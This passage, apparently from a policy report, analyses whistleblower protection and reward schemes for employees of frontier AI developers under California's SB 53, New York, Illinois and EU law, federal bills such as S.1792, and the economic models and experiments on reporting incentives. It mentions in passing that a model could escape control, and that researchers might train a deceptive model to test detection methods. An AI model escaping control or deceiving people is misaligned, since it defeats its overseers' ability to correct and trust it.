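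LawAI identified a flaw in the channel. An employee may use it on the basis of a good-faith belief, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore lose her job and have no claim under SB 53 if the company worked out who she was.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects employees who reasonably believe that an activity, policy or practice of their employer poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a risk of significant harm to even one person can qualify. The law doesn't list qualifying weapons or set a minimum number of deaths. Employees have the same protection whether or not they work on a safety team.

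A New York employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. The law makes exceptions for imminent and serious danger, and for cases where the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The executives in the test case have read the results and gone ahead, so one of the exceptions should apply.

The law also covers former employees and individual contractors. It probably would not cover the evaluator, who works for a testing organisation, because the dangerous practice is the developer's rather than her employer's. The same problem arises under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which also refers to the practices "of the employer". Illinois may treat some people a company calls contractors as its employees, but probably not the staff of an independent laboratory.

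Otherwise, the Illinois act would protect both insiders, because it covers reports to a government agency based on a good-faith belief that there is a substantial and specific danger.

New York and Illinois also have laws written for frontier developers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was amended to bring it close to California's SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the transparency provisions of the RAISE Act and Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act as substantially identical to those of SB 53. The Illinois law also requires independent audits, which had not started when Bullock wrote in July 2026.

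These two laws help whistleblowers mainly by creating more violations to report. An employee who knows that the company skipped a required audit or hid a serious incident can report a specific breach without having to persuade anyone that a future disaster is likely. This helps even in states that already protect reports of danger.

The New York and Illinois laws give whistleblowers more protection than California's does, but fewer people at frontier developers can use them. For example, a researcher in San Francisco whose contract is governed by California law can't choose New York's stronger protection.

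### The European Union

EU law protects people who report breaches of the law, but not people who report dangers that break no law. Like nuclear and aviation regulation, however, the EU's AI Act makes it illegal to leave many dangers unaddressed. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include help with biological weapons. A company that found such a risk and released the model without adequate safeguards would probably be breaking the act, even if it published the results honestly. EU law would then protect someone who reported the release, although the same release would be lawful in California.

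The EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It covers workers, former workers, job applicants, volunteers, shareholders, the self-employed, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It is the only regime in the table with a good chance of protecting the outside evaluator. The directive also covers relatives who could suffer reprisals at work, which LawAI thinks matters in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI.

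To be protected, a European whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true, and she may go straight to the authorities without telling her employer. If she sues over a reprisal, the court presumes that her report caused it unless the employer proves otherwise. That is better for her than the American contributing-factor test, under which she must first show some connection between the report and the reprisal.

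The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. For its first eight months, anonymity was the main protection the tool offered to someone reporting only a breach of the AI Act.

Anyone in San Francisco can also use the tool, but the directive would probably not protect them if they were dismissed for reporting. It works through the employment laws of member states, and a California court is unlikely to apply German or Irish law to a dismissal in San Francisco. An American employee would mostly rely on the office to keep her name secret.

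### If the company never releases the model

Now suppose the company keeps the model to itself and uses it to speed up its own research. California law still protects the safety researcher, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release. But she would find it harder to show a specific and substantial danger. The public can't use the model, so she would have to argue that someone might steal it or that the company's own staff might misuse it.

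The engineer has fewer possible violations to report, because SB 53 requires a release report only when a company deploys a model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party. A large frontier developer still has to cover internal use in its safety framework. It also has to send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. If the engineer knew that the company had skipped a summary, section 1102.5 would protect a report about it.

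Showing the model to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment either. The evaluator may therefore know about a dangerous model that the company has not publicly disclosed, without gaining any protection. California's law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. These limits could matter if the model's only outside user were a government agency.

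The general laws in New York and Illinois refer to an employer's practices, so they can apply whether or not anyone outside the company has access. The researcher and the engineer would have the same difficulty showing that the danger was specific enough.

EU law protects whistleblowers much less when a company uses a model only internally. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly depend on the company placing the model on the EU market, so there may be no breach to report and therefore no protection under the directive. This is a serious omission because a model can be stolen or escape control before anyone sells access to it.

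### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would give AI workers their own federal protection. Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons introduced it with four other senators in May 2025. They aimed to counter severance agreements and NDAs that deter people from going to the federal government, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons's office.

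The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress, and internal reports to a supervisor or someone with authority to deal with the problem. No contract could waive these rights or force a whistleblower into arbitration first. A successful claimant would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

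The result in the test case would be the same whether or not the company released the model, because the bill covers the development, deployment and use of AI. The bill separately protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, so the engineer could report a badly protected server without having to show that the model was dangerous.

The bill may still not protect the evaluator. It defines an employer as someone who pays the covered individual for work, and Gitau and colleagues point out that independent laboratories often test models under unpaid partnerships. Even when the developer pays, it pays the laboratory, not the researcher. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public model under a written agreement.

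They also object that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. A researcher who reported that her employer had broken SB 53 would have no federal protection unless her report also concerned a qualifying danger or security lapse. California law would protect her, so this gap matters more to people who work outside California.

The bill's deadlines may also be a problem. Gitau and colleagues credit the bill with allowing six years to bring a claim, or three from discovery. But those periods apply to lawsuits, and a whistleblower can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department and waiting 180 days. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, but it borrows the procedure of AIR21, the aviation law, which has a 90-day deadline. If courts apply that deadline, someone who waited four months to complain could lose the right to sue.

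### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Where nobody has broken federal law, S.1792 protects reports of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI, not reports of the danger alone. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about the response. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law contains them, that courts would need years to interpret them, and that whistleblowers would have to establish both the danger and the company's failure to deal with it. An employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had no protection.

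A plausible purpose of requiring a poor response by the developer to a danger is to separate complaints about neglect from general objections to building powerful AI. Every frontier model carries some risk, and a developer that finds a danger and fixes it has done what the public would want.

The burden on whistleblowers is also somewhat lighter than the criticism suggests. The bill protects reports of conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be a violation, and its definition of a violation includes a failure to respond. The researcher would therefore have to prove only that she could reasonably have thought the response was inadequate, not that it was. That would be easy in the test case, because the company read the results and released the model with no safeguards.

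The case would be harder if the company had added a filter that blocked the most obvious questions about pathogens. She might think the filter useless while the company's experts called it sufficient, and a judge with no background in biology would have to decide whether her view was reasonable.

The disputed words cause the most trouble when an employee first reports a danger. Suppose the researcher gets her results on Monday, tells her manager that afternoon and loses her job on Tuesday. The company has had no time to respond to the danger, so its lawyers could argue that she had not yet reported any failure. The bill would then give the least protection to the earliest internal warning, which is the one most likely to prevent harm easily. Deleting the disputed words would solve this problem, and so would adding a clause to protect anyone who reports a danger before the company has responded.

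### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed adding nearly the same protections to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They said it extended protection to contractors, but S.1792 already covered them.

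It is unclear whether the amendment survived. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the bill it approved on June 16 and the one the House passed on July 22. The senators filed their amendment after the committee approved its bill, so the negotiated text could include it only if the House had passed something similar or the negotiators had added it. The committee's announcement does not mention the amendment. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version that day and had not settled all their differences. As of December 8, there was no final defence bill, and the amendment was not law.

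The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is much broader. It would set up federal transparency rules and independent audits for frontier developers. Its whistleblower section would protect only people who report a violation of federal law, which would leave out all three people in the test case. Bullock thinks highly of the draft's safety rules but calls the lack of effective whistleblower protection "a serious defect". He argues that state laws already protect reports of violations, so a federal version adds little.

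The draft could leave some whistleblowers, including the safety researcher in San Francisco, with less protection than they have now. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not laws that apply generally. Section 1102.5 and the general laws of New York and Illinois would probably stay in force. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk applies only to frontier developers, so a court might strike it down along with the rest of that law.

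Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix the whistleblower section. In July, the audit and transparency proposals also became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

### Whether 10^26 operations is the right line

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The threshold is meant to identify the most powerful models, on the assumption that they need the most computing power.

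That assumption could fail, because a company might find a way to train an equally capable model with less computing power. Its staff could still be protected, since a single model over the computing threshold makes a company a frontier developer. The whistleblower part of SB 53 then covers dangers from any of the company's foundation models, meaning broadly trained, general-purpose ones, so a safety researcher could report even a small model that helps with biological weapons.

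The ordinary engineer would have a bigger problem, because there might be no violation to report. SB 53's publishing duties apply only to frontier models, so a company could release a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and break no rule by not publishing its test results. A company that matched the most capable models without ever training one with more than 10^26 operations would fall outside SB 53 entirely, and even its safety researchers would have to rely on section 1102.5.

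Employees deciding whether to risk their careers by relying on SB 53 may also not know whether it covers their company. That depends on how much computing power the company has used, which companies often keep secret. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, so its rules would cover many models that SB 53 does not. S.1792 has no computing threshold, which is simpler for employees.

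### Why the drafters kept the laws narrow

The California Legislature said it set some of these limits to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it acknowledged that their models might later pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. This is a reasonable argument for sparing small companies the cost of audits and reports, but a less convincing one for withholding whistleblower protection, which costs a company very little unless it retaliates against a whistleblower.

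Secrecy is a better reason to limit who can receive a report. A description of how a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone make one, and a leaked security report could help a thief. SB 53 therefore protects reports to officials and superiors but not to journalists, and it exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. Officials who pass a report to another agency must strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. These precautions address the risk of leaks without restricting which employees may report.

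The legislature did not explain in its findings why only covered employees may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. LawAI suggests one advantage of this limit is that people responsible for handling critical incidents are likely to make better-informed reports. A regulator with few AI experts could waste weeks on rumours from employees in unrelated jobs, such as billing.

But the rule excludes people because of their jobs, when what matters is what they know. A billing engineer who has read the test results may know more about this danger than a safety specialist who has not. SB 53 requires reasonable cause, which should filter out rumours from either. The company also decides who is responsible for safety, so it has some control over who can report on it. Until a court decides what "responsible" means, cautious employees may keep quiet even if the law would protect them.

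New York gives every employee the right to report a substantial and specific danger if they reasonably believe it exists. California could do the same without allowing disclosure to the press or weakening its protection for trade secrets. Whether the agencies that receive the reports could act on them is a separate problem.

### No payment for a warning

None of these laws or proposals is known to offer rewards. SB 53 and S.1792 contain no reward clause, and the EU directive doesn't require member states to pay rewards. A whistleblower can win compensation for retaliation, but not for the warning itself, even if it proves correct.

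Copying the SEC's programme into SB 53 would not change much. The SEC pays whistleblowers only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and SB 53's penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, so a single violation could not qualify. Without that minimum, a 30 percent share of the largest penalty for one violation would be $300,000. The safety researcher in the test case would get nothing either way, because the company broke no law.

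## What economic theory says about paying for reports of catastrophic risk

Economic models of whistleblower rewards usually have two players, an employee who knows about a violation and an employer who profits from it. Economists built most of these models with fraud in mind. They are useful for catastrophic risk mainly because they show how much a reward programme depends on having a violation to prove and a fine to collect.

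### When an insider reports and when a firm complies

In the simplest model, an insider reports if

*qR + m > c*

where *R* is the reward, *q* is the chance that a true report succeeds, *m* is the moral satisfaction of reporting, in money terms, and *c* is the expected cost of reprisal. That cost is the chance of reprisal multiplied by the loss it would cause.

Suppose an engineer would lose $400,000 in earnings if her employer fired her for reporting, and she thinks there is a 50 percent chance of that, so her expected cost is $200,000. A $500,000 reward that she has a 30 percent chance of receiving is worth $150,000, so she stays silent unless she values a clear conscience at more than $50,000. A law that halved her risk of being fired would cut her expected cost to $100,000, which is less than the expected reward, so the money alone would be enough for her to report.

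The firm obeys the law if

*pqF > g*

where *p* is the chance that an insider reports a violation, *F* is the sanction and *g* is the firm's gain from the violation. If breaking a rule is worth $10 million and the fine is $30 million, the firm obeys once it puts the combined chance of a report and a conviction above one in three. A reward makes reports more likely, so it can deter violations even if the state never has to pay anyone. But *p* and *q* can't exceed 1. If the fine is smaller than the gain, no reward will make the firm obey.

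### How large the reward should be

*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati 2016) models employees who suffer personally for reporting their firm and who can also lie. The more they suffer, the more the state has to pay to keep reports coming and firms honest. Past a certain point, though, the best reward in the model is zero, so firms break the law but no employee suffers for reporting them.

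The risk of false reports has a similar effect. If a court may fine an honest firm because an employee lied, the firm gains less from being honest. The state can restore that incentive by raising the reward, which makes a guilty firm more likely to be reported. But when lies succeed often enough, a reward large enough to deter firms is also very likely to tempt employees to lie, and Givati again finds that the best reward is zero.

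Both results come from weighing the drawbacks of whistleblowing against the harm from violations. If a violation could kill thousands of people, it should take much greater hardship for whistleblowers, or a much worse problem with false reports, to justify paying nothing.

In the model, paying whistleblowers is better than hiring investigators when false reports rarely succeed, because a reward only transfers money while an investigation uses people's time. This reasoning probably understates the cost of rewards for reports of technical dangers, since someone with scarce expertise still has to check each report. Beri and Baker conclude from Givati's work that a firm's incentive to comply depends on how often false reports succeed and hardly at all on how many are sent, but the agency that has to read them will care about both.

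In a later model, *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) found that the reward should rise with the ratio of the firm's gain to the sanction. A lesser offence with a small fine may therefore need a larger reward than a serious one, because only a high chance of a report will deter it. The reward should also be higher for people with more to lose, such as a young employee at a start-up compared with a car worker about to retire. A fixed share of the fine instead pays least when the fine is smallest, and it does not adjust for what the whistleblower has to lose.

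### How motives change the best policy

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, studied how readily an agency should act on tips and how heavily it should punish the firms it catches, but left out rewards. The answer depends on whether people report to clear their conscience, to benefit society or to hurt their employer. In general, under the best policy, the agency neither imposes the largest possible penalty nor pursues every complaint, even when pursuing complaints costs nothing.

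If a chemical plant has a small leak, an employee with a guilty conscience may report it whatever the agency does next. A colleague who cares about the public might keep quiet if the fine would close the plant and put 500 people out of work. Someone with a grudge would welcome that fine, and might report a leak too small to matter. An agency that always imposes the maximum fine could therefore lose reports from employees who care about the public and get more trivial reports from employees with grudges.

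Whistleblowers often have more than one motive, which makes it hard for an agency to sort reports by motive. Beri and Baker found signs of a moral motive in at least 26 of their 30 cases and of a grudge in at least ten. When the danger is catastrophic, a public-spirited employee has less reason to worry about the size of the fine, because the harm she could prevent is much greater than the harm the fine would do to the company. The agency also has less reason to care why she reported the danger.

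### Pricing out fabricated claims

A common objection to rewards is that people will invent violations to collect them. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, modelled an employee who receives *R* if the court convicts the firm and pays a penalty *f* if it does not. The firm also retaliates, at a cost *P* to the employee. If *n* is the chance that the court wrongly clears a guilty firm, a true report pays when

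*(1 − n)R − nf − P > 0*

If *a* is the chance that the court wrongly convicts an innocent firm, a fabricated report pays when

*aR − (1 − a)f − P > 0*

The state wants a reward large enough to bring in true reports but too small to tempt anyone to lie. Suppose retaliation costs the employee $2 million, the penalty for a failed claim is $500,000, and the court rejects 20 percent of true claims and accepts 20 percent of false ones. Any reward between about $2.6 million and $12 million will then achieve both aims. If both error rates rise to 40 percent, the range shrinks to between about $3.7 million and $5.75 million. Of the policies that Buccirossi and colleagues consider, only making the court more accurate clearly encourages true reports while deterring false ones. Raising the reward encourages both kinds of report, and raising the penalty deters both.

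This is a problem for warnings about catastrophe, because the evidence may be too ambiguous for any court or agency to judge very accurately. The model also does not account for sincere warnings that turn out to be mistaken. If the state punished everyone whose warning did not hold up, few people would report a danger they were only fairly sure about. The penalty has to be limited to deliberate lies, which is roughly what the reasonable-belief standard does. A more elaborate version of the model comes closer to that limit by holding a separate trial for fabrication.

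Heavier punishment for firms can also backfire when nobody can check an accusation. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser and several potential victims. When the punishment is large compared with the abuser's gain, each victim's decision to report depends more on whether the others will, and the reports can become almost useless as evidence. One remedy is to reduce the punishment. The problem should be less serious when a danger is recorded in test logs than when the evidence is somebody's memory of a meeting.

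### Staged violations and hush money

Beri and Baker explain that a reward must stay below the sanction, or the employer and employee can profit by colluding. If the fine is $1 million and the reward is $3 million, they can arrange a violation, report it, pay the fine and split the remaining $2 million. Dodd-Frank rules this out by capping rewards at 30 percent of the sanction.

A low reward, however, makes it easier for the firm to buy the employee's silence. If a report would certainly cost the firm a $10 million fine and earn the employee $3 million, both are better off if the firm pays her $5 million to keep quiet, perhaps through a promotion or a generous severance package. Buccirossi and colleagues show that outbidding the firm may take a reward larger than the fine. With 20 percent error rates and a penalty for failed claims equal to the reward, the reward would have to be a third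 larger than the fine if the deal cost nothing to arrange. A programme that keeps its reward below the fine therefore has to rely on such deals being difficult to arrange.

Deals to buy a potential whistleblower's silence are usually hard to make. Economist Robin Hanson points out in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* that a firm can't be sure nobody else has the same evidence, and that a person who has sold her silence can come back for more money. An offer of such a deal may also be a trap. But these obstacles are weaker when only three or four people know about a danger, as may happen with a secret research project.

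Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that the law should not require employees to report internally first, because guilty managers would then know whom to pay to stay silent. This advice is sensible for fraud by top executives but less convincing for safety problems, which often only the company can fix quickly.

Iwasaki (2025) modelled this trade-off in *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*. As the reward for reporting externally rises, employees at first become more likely to report internally. One likely reason is that managers have more to fear from ignoring a warning. Beyond a certain amount, internal reporting declines and eventually disappears. Iwasaki explains that an employee who persuades her employer not to commit a crime loses the chance of a reward, and this loss grows with the reward. External reports also need stronger evidence, and the harm can grow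 while she collects it. The best reward balances preventing violations through internal reports against deterring them through external ones. Because punishment cannot undo a catastrophe, this is an argument for letting people report internally without giving up their reward, as the SEC's 120-day rule does.

### Hiding a report among other inspections

An agency that acts on a report may reveal who made it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies a wrongdoer who can threaten to retaliate if the authorities intervene. If the authorities respond too predictably to reports, the wrongdoer can target those threats accurately and people stop reporting. Some randomness in the response makes an intervention weaker evidence that anyone reported.

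Suppose only one employee at a laboratory knows about a danger, and her employer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she will report it. If the regulator inspects only after reports, an inspection proves that she reported the danger. If the regulator also inspects 20 percent of laboratories that nobody has reported, an inspection raises the probability that she reported it to only 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36 percent, so she can plausibly deny it.

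The regulator could add more noise by ignoring a fifth of the reports it receives, but that would lower the figure only to 31 percent, far too little to justify ignoring reports that might prevent a catastrophe. Random inspections provide most of the protection, although they cost money and won't help an employee whose company retaliates on suspicion alone. The method is also much less practical for halting projects, since no regulator could stop one laboratory in five at random.

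### No fine before the disaster, too little money after it

If a whistleblower's reward is a percentage of the fine, it is zero when a company runs a serious risk without breaking any rule, because there is no fine. Legislators can solve part of this problem by making it illegal to skip a safety test or hide its result, but they then have to set the fine high enough for a percentage of it to motivate someone to report.

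The fine after a disaster could be more than the company can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm will treat any liability larger than its assets as equal to those assets. The paper's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

Suppose an accident at the plant would cost $5 billion, and a $10 million safety system would cut its probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The system would save society an expected $25 million, so the utility should buy it. But the utility can lose only its $100 million, so the system reduces its expected losses by just $500,000. If it cares only about money, it will build the plant without the system. Rewarding whistleblowers can't fix this, because even if whistleblowers revealed every shortcut after an accident, the utility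 would still have only $100 million to lose.

In theory, a 30 percent share of that $100 million would still earn a whistleblower $30 million. But the victims would want the same money, and by then her information could only help explain the accident.

Compulsory liability insurance is one of Shavell's remedies. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, it will charge a reckless firm more, and the firm will take proper care. If it can't, insurance may make the firm less careful. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover. It might cut back on inspections or staff training that the insurer cannot observe, because its own money is no longer at risk. Employees can observe these cuts, so it could be useful for them to report to the insurer.

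Shavell also considers direct safety regulation and criminal penalties. Both can apply before anyone is hurt, and a manager may fear prison even if the firm owns little. But a prison sentence raises no money to pay a whistleblower.

### What a California researcher would earn

Suppose the safety researcher in San Francisco reports that her company has broken its own published safety framework. SB 53 caps penalties, so a 30 percent share for one violation would be at most $300,000, and she would receive nothing if Dodd-Frank's threshold applied. Suppose she also holds nearly $2 million in company equity, about as much as one departing OpenAI employee stood to lose.

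If she considers only the money, she needs at least a *c* ÷ *R* chance of success to break even. The table rounds her equity up to $2 million and compares SB 53 with a hypothetical law that fines a company 1 percent of its revenue, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

| Programme | Reward | Break-even chance if she is sure to lose her equity | Break-even chance if the risk of losing it is 50% |
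|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalty, with Dodd-Frank's threshold | $0 | None is high enough | None is high enough |
| SB 53 penalty, 30% share, no threshold | $300,000 | None is high enough | None is high enough |
| 1% of revenue, 10% share | $5 million | 40% | 20% |
| 1% of revenue, 30% share | $15 million | 13% | 7% |

Even if her report was certain to succeed, a $300,000 award would be worth the risk only if the chance of losing her equity was below 15 percent. Several violations in one case would raise the award, but even seven maximum penalties would earn her only $2.1 million. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of sanctions than the SEC does, unless the sanctions are high enough. A larger share would not be enough under SB 53, because the whole $1 million penalty would cover only half of her equity.

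The penalty is also too small to deter the company. A firm with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than two hours, so it could profit from a violation that brought a major release forward by a day, even if it were certain to be caught. A $50 million fine with a 50 percent chance of a report and a conviction would deter any violation worth less than $25 million. The law therefore needs larger penalties whether or not it pays whistleblowers.

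Larger rewards may change whom companies hire. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, argue that employers may avoid hiring likely whistleblowers. An AI company might then avoid safety specialists with a record of speaking up, who are among the people most likely to recognise a danger. In the paper's model, this problem arises if the reward depends on the benefit of the report, but not if it depends on the worker's productivity.

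### Fixed awards from public funds

The state could instead pay a fixed sum, say $5 million, for information that leads a regulator to confirm a serious danger the company had not disclosed. The award would not depend on a violation, a fine or the company's solvency. Of the payments considered so far, only this one could go to the researcher whose company lawfully released a dangerous model. She would need the same chance of success as in the table's third row.

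Fixed awards also give people less reason to wait. Suppose an insider knows about a violation that would bring a $4 million fine today or a $20 million fine next year, after the harm has spread. If the award is 30 percent of the fine, she can have $1.2 million now or $6 million later. If she cares only about money, she will wait unless she thinks there is more than an 80 percent chance that someone else will expose it first. Dodd-Frank's threshold can have the same effect, since a $900,000 case pays nothing until it grows. A fixed award for the first person to report removes the benefit of waiting, and an award that shrank over time would penalise delay.

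The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a confirmed danger. Suppose employees at 1,000 projects send in warnings, hoping for an award, and only ten of the projects are dangerous. If reviewers recognise nine of those ten but wrongly flag 5 percent of the safe projects, they will also flag about 50 safe ones. The state would pay $45 million for true warnings and nearly $250 million for false ones, and it might halt 50 harmless projects. A second independent review of the flagged projects, with the same error rates, would leave about eight dangerous projects and two or three safe ones flagged. But it would take time and require more experts, who are already hard to find.

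AI could make it harder to sort credible reports from baseless ones, because it makes reports so easy to write. *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* warns that abuse will grow once people who mass-produce tips start using AI. A fixed award would be open to the same abuse if anyone could claim it without inside evidence.

A fixed award with no fine also breaks the rule that the reward must stay below the sanction. A failing company could stage a danger and share the $5 million with the employee who reported it. The company would lose money if the regulator halted the project, which is also a sanction, and the delay cost more than the award. The threat of a halt would not stop an employee from planting a danger on her own, so the programme would have to refuse awards to anyone who helped to cause the problem.

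### Bounties paid from fines and insurance

Hanson would use bounties to enforce almost all criminal law. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, he proposes that everyone carry insurance against legal penalties, that courts punish most crimes with fines, and that anyone who proves a crime in court receive a bounty. Because the insurer pays the fine, it matters less whether the offender can afford it. The insurer also has a reason to monitor its customers before they do anything wrong.

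Hanson suggests in *Foom Liability* that AI companies should be strictly liable for near misses, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful, with larger payments for closer misses. These payments could fund whistleblower rewards before any catastrophe happened. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the scheme would need insiders willing to report them.

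Hanson sets the fine at the harm from the offence divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the authorities catch half of such projects. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the fine would be about $2 billion before enforcement costs. An insurer might cover that, but hardly any could cover the full $100 billion. If the chance of disaster is instead 0.01 percent, the fine should be only $20 million. A court would have to choose between those figures, perhaps with no past disaster to guide it, and the insurer would have to predict the court's choice.

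A large gap between fine and bounty can also discourage warnings. Hanson says that if the fine is much larger, say more than three times the bounty, the law would have to forbid hush-money deals and most contact between bounty hunters and insurers. A hunter who saw a crime coming could then no longer sell the insurer a warning, and might wait for the crime and collect the bounty. Hanson accepts this loss because insurers would do most of the prevention themselves. That may be reasonable for burglary, but it is too great a loss when the crime could cause a catastrophe.

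Hanson also suggests that a bounty could rise with the time since the crime, so that hunters earn more for difficult cases. This makes sense for an old murder, but if a dangerous project is still running, a rising bounty would pay people to delay reporting it.

The website Extinction Bounties, which supports the idea, also acknowledges that researchers may avoid any advanced work, including work on safety, if fines are huge and the rules are vague. A team that trained a model to deceive people, so that it could test ways of detecting deception, would be an obvious target for a bounty hunter.

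## Experiments on whether rewards and protection lead people to report

In a laboratory, researchers can test whether people respond to rewards and the threat of dismissal as economic models assume. They know who broke a rule, who saw it happen and who kept quiet, information outsiders rarely have about a real company.

In *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) sort the research into surveys about imagined cases, people's recollections of real ones, staged wrongdoing and economic games. The experiments on rewards and protection are mostly games in which students decide whether to report one another, with small sums of real money at stake.

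### How people respond to small payments

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, put 505 participants into groups of five and gave each person 100 points, worth €5. One member could change the split, which raised his own total and one other member's to 120, cut a third member's to 60 and left the last two unchanged. The instructions did not describe this change as misconduct. One of the two unaffected members did not see his choice. The other three members could each offer to pay 6 points to inform that person, who could then deduct points from the member who had changed the split.

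The table shows how many witnesses chose to report under each incentive.

| Incentive | All witnesses | Gained from the switch | Unaffected | Lost from the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Instruction to report, with no penalty | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Reward of €0.50 | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Reward of €2.50 | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of €0.50 for silence | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
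| Fine of €2.50 for silence | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

The smaller reward left a whistleblower only €0.20 better off after the cost of reporting, yet it more than doubled the reporting rate. The larger reward made a clear difference only among witnesses who had gained from the switch. These witnesses are the most relevant group, because most people who know about a dangerous project also gain from it through a salary, a bonus or shares.

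Fines worked best, but the game imposed them automatically on any selected witness who kept quiet. A regulator can't fine a silent witness it doesn't know about, so Schmolke and Utikal consider rewards the better choice in practice. The instruction to report is more interesting for lawmakers because it raised reporting from 33 to 55 percent, even though nobody enforced it and it cost nothing.

Whether witnesses reported also depended on who received the report. In a second experiment, with 364 participants and no incentives, witnesses who had lost money chose to report 76 percent of the time if the recipient had also lost money, but only 41 percent of the time if the recipient had gained. They expected recipients who had gained to punish less, and those recipients did deduct fewer points, an average of 8 compared with 73 for recipients who had lost. This suggests that internal channels may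 work poorly when they lead to a manager whose bonus depends on the project.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran a game set up more like a company, with 471 participants at a Californian university. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first solved puzzles as a team to build loyalty. The manager could then break the law to double a fund the three shared, at a cost of $1 to each of six participants who played the public. An employee could pay $2.50 to report the manager, who would lose $7.

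Butler and colleagues offered some employees $5 for reporting, a net gain of $2.50. They also varied, by session, whether members of the public knew that the manager's law-breaking cost them money and whether the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| What the public knew and could do | Would report without a reward | Would report for $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its loss, no messages | 5 of 26 (19%) | 20 of 34 (59%) |
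| Unaware of its loss, could send messages | 2 of 22 (9%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Aware of its loss, no messages | 5 of 22 (23%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Aware of its loss, could send messages | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |

The reward raised reporting by at least 30 percentage points in three of the four settings and had no effect in the fourth. The prospect of being judged made employees less willing to report when the public didn't know it had suffered a loss, probably because they expected to be seen as snitches. It made them much more willing when the public knew and the whistleblower would be paid.

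It is unclear which rows best describe a hidden danger, because the public is unaware of it at first but may learn of it after a successful report. Dodd-Frank protects a whistleblower's identity, while a qui tam relator has to file a lawsuit that normally becomes public. Given these results, either approach could discourage some people, which is a reason to keep names secret by default and let whistleblowers reveal themselves if they choose.

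### Whether money weakens moral motives

Some psychologists and economists worry that paying people to report weakens their moral motivation to do so. An employee who would report a danger because it is the right thing to do may hesitate if a reward makes her look greedy, to others or to herself. If enough employees hesitate, a reward could reduce the number of reports.

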